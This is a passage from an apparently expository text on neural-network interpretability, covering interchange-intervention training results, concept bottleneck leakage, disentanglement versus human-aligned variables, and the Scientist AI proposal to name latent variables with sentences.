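| Training | New colour combinations | New size combinations | New directions | Longer routes |
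|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 56.0 | 41.7 | 0.0 | 5.7 |
| Predicting the variables | 76.9 | 39.5 | 0.0 | 9.1 |
| Interchange | 74.1 | 65.7 | 0.3 | 10.2 |
| Both | 80.4 | 74.8 | 14.7 | 25.8 |

Interchange training alone did no better on colours than simply training the network to predict the variables, and combining the two methods still failed on most of the harder commands. Training the network on the right intermediate variables did not ensure that it could use them in unfamiliar situations.

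The third benchmark provides the clearest evidence about internal structure, because two kinds of training produced almost the same behaviour with different internal mechanisms. BERT, a pretrained language model, had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Training on extra examples built from the causal model made its answers nearly perfect, but interchange accuracy stayed very low. Interchange training brought both answer accuracy and interchange accuracy close to 100% when the designers assigned the variable to the sixth layer or a later one.

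### The need for a causal model

In all these tests, the networks had standard architectures and the training objective supplied the constraint. The designer also had to provide a complete causal model of the relevant steps. For adding three numbers, the designer could just as well choose x + z or y + z as the intermediate sum instead of x + y. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) considers all three sums for GPT-2 small, a trained language model, along with the possibilities that a layer has not yet added any of the numbers or has already added them all. Interchange training avoids this uncertainty by imposing one choice. For most of what a language model does, such as writing a letter, nobody knows how to write down the intermediate variables.

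The designer must also choose suitable neurons. In the digit task, each quarter of the layer had to lie directly above its digit, and layers near the output did not work. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks Applied to Glucose Prediction* (2025), which applies the method to people with type 1 diabetes, also notes that the choice of assignment can change the results.

Even completely successful training guarantees only that the chosen algorithm is one valid description of the network. The XOR network had perfect assignments for two algorithms, and training it to pass the swap test for one would not necessarily make it fail the test for the other.

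### Units with labels

A designer who lacks a full causal model may still have labels for some useful concepts. Concept bottleneck models, which Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020, use these labels to assign meanings to units. In a network that identifies bird species, for example, the first part learns from people's labels to estimate concepts such as "red wings" and "long beak", with one unit for each. The second part predicts the species from these units alone. If the unit for "red wings" is wrong, a person can correct it and see how the prediction changes.

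The architecture forces all the information through the units, but the labels determine only part of what the units carry. Suppose the "red wings" unit gives these probabilities:

| | Bird on land | Bird on water |
|---|---|---|
| Red wings | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Other wings | 0.05 | 0.10 |

With 0.5 as the cutoff between yes and no, the unit is right every time. But the second part of the network can also use the exact value to infer whether the bird is on water. This is another form of leakage. It makes explanations misleading, because the network seems to use wing colour when it is partly using the background. It also interferes with corrections. If a person sets the unit to 1 for a red-winged bird on land, the second part may treat the bird as if it were on water.

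Mahinpei and colleagues demonstrated leakage in 2021 with handwritten digits. Their bottleneck had two units, trained to recognise fours and fives. The task was to tell odd from even among the other eight digits. The correct value of both units is "no" for all eight, so correct yes-or-no labels would be useless for this task. A classifier that received the units' exact values still did better than chance, presumably because some digits look more like a four or a five than others.

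Rounding each unit to 0 or 1 removes the information in the table above, since 0.90 and 0.95 both become 1. It can also lower accuracy, because the second part no longer receives a measure of how certain each concept is. Information can still leak through mistakes. If the unit for red wings wrongly outputs 1 mainly when a bird is on water, that 1 is still evidence of water. Another remedy is to add unlabelled units for whatever the labelled concepts leave out, which makes training less likely to encode this information in the labelled units, but part of the bottleneck then has no known meaning.

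Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2023), in *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder*, show that leakage is a failure of disentanglement, and that accuracy on the concept labels cannot detect it. They detect it with an earlier measure, which fixes one true variable, changes the others by intervention, and records how much the unit's value changes. In the bird example, if half of the birds are on water, the unit's average for red wings is 0.925. Placing every bird on water raises that average to 0.95, a shift of 0.025. The shift is the same for other wing colors, and would be zero if the unit had no leakage.

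To calculate this score, researchers need to change one true variable at a time, which they can do with rendered images but rarely with photographs. The score allows the wing's colour and the background to be correlated in the data, because it measures only whether changing one affects the unit for the other.

### Recovered variables that people cannot read

A representation with no leakage can still be hard to understand. Marconato and colleagues distinguish disentanglement from alignment, which also requires that a particular person can understand the learned variables. Theorems that recover variables only up to a separate re-encoding of each one don't guarantee alignment, because that person may not understand the re-encoded variables.

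How much trouble the re-encoding causes depends on the kind of variable:

- **A single continuous variable.** A smooth, invertible re-encoding of a lamp's brightness can only stretch the scale or reverse it. Someone who looks at a few images can work out which end is bright.
- **A category.** If a network numbers eight shapes from 1 to 8, it can do so in 40,320 ways. Each one recovers the shape perfectly, but a person needs to know which number stands for which shape.
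- **A block of several variables.** The theorems for object slots allow a ball's two coordinates to be scrambled together, so neither learned number need correspond to anything that people have a word for.

Labels can show how a network has re-encoded the known variables, and a few may be enough if the re-encoding is simple. But labels from a general collection may not suit the person who has to use them. Marconato and colleagues point out that a doctor may need the term "intraepithelial" in an explanation, while the same term means nothing to a patient. Two people can also attach different meanings to the same word. A representation may therefore be interpretable to one person and not to another, even though its identifiability doesn't depend on who uses it.

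People's concepts may also not match the recovered variables one to one. The engineer, for example, had to work out the voltage from temperature and current. Some concepts also affect each other. A person expects turning up the heating to change both a room's temperature and how comfortable it is. For such cases, Marconato and colleagues connect alignment to causal abstraction, the relationship that the swap test checks. The network's variables then have to respond to changes as the person's concepts do.

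### Variables named by sentences

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes Scientist AI, a design for a system that estimates probabilities without pursuing goals of its own. The design is meant to avoid translation by using sentences as the names of the variables. Each variable is a true-or-false statement, such as "the bridge is safe". A person can enter this statement and receive a probability without having to find the right neurons.

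The design also separates facts from what people say about them. Only direct measurements, completed computations and proofs enter the data as facts. If an inspector reports that a bridge is safe, the data set records "the inspector wrote that the bridge is safe", with the source and date. The statement "the bridge is safe" is a latent variable, which the system uses to explain the report. For every claim someone asserts in the data, the system must consider the claim's truth as one possible explanation for the assertion. This gives the variable a training signal even if nobody ever observes its value directly.

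The naming is meant to stop the system from merely imitating people. An ordinary language model learns which words are likely to come next, so its answer to a question about the bridge may reflect what an inspector would write. Scientist AI has separate variables for the inspector's words and the condition of the bridge, and the user can choose which to ask about.

But a variable may not represent what its name describes. Suppose that in all the data, inspectors approve every safe bridge and reject every unsafe one. The variable called "the bridge is safe" could then track either the bridge's condition or the opinion an inspector would have of it, because both fit the data equally well. The two differ only when a bridge has a flaw that inspectors cannot see, which is when a correct answer matters most. The same problem arose with formality and politeness when they always changed together.

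Bengio and colleagues accept that wording alone does not determine what a variable means, and that a wider pattern of evidence must do this. They expect the variable to represent the bridge's true condition because that would explain many records at once, such as inspection reports, sensor readings and later repairs. A variable for inspectors' opinions would leave the sensor readings and repairs to be explained separately. They also expect the structure of language to extend the distinction between facts and claims to subjects with few direct measurements. Their argument assumes both, and they say these assumptions still need empirical support.

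The proposal leaves much of the design open, and gives requirements but no finished algorithm for converting ordinary text into labelled statements. The statements name only the system's questions, answers and explicit reasoning steps, not the internal values of the neural network that computes the probabilities. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that these values could contain beliefs that never appear as statements. They argue that their safety guarantee does not depend on ruling this out, because causing serious harm would require a pattern of many coordinated errors, which they expect to be rare when training never rewards a prediction for its effects on the world.
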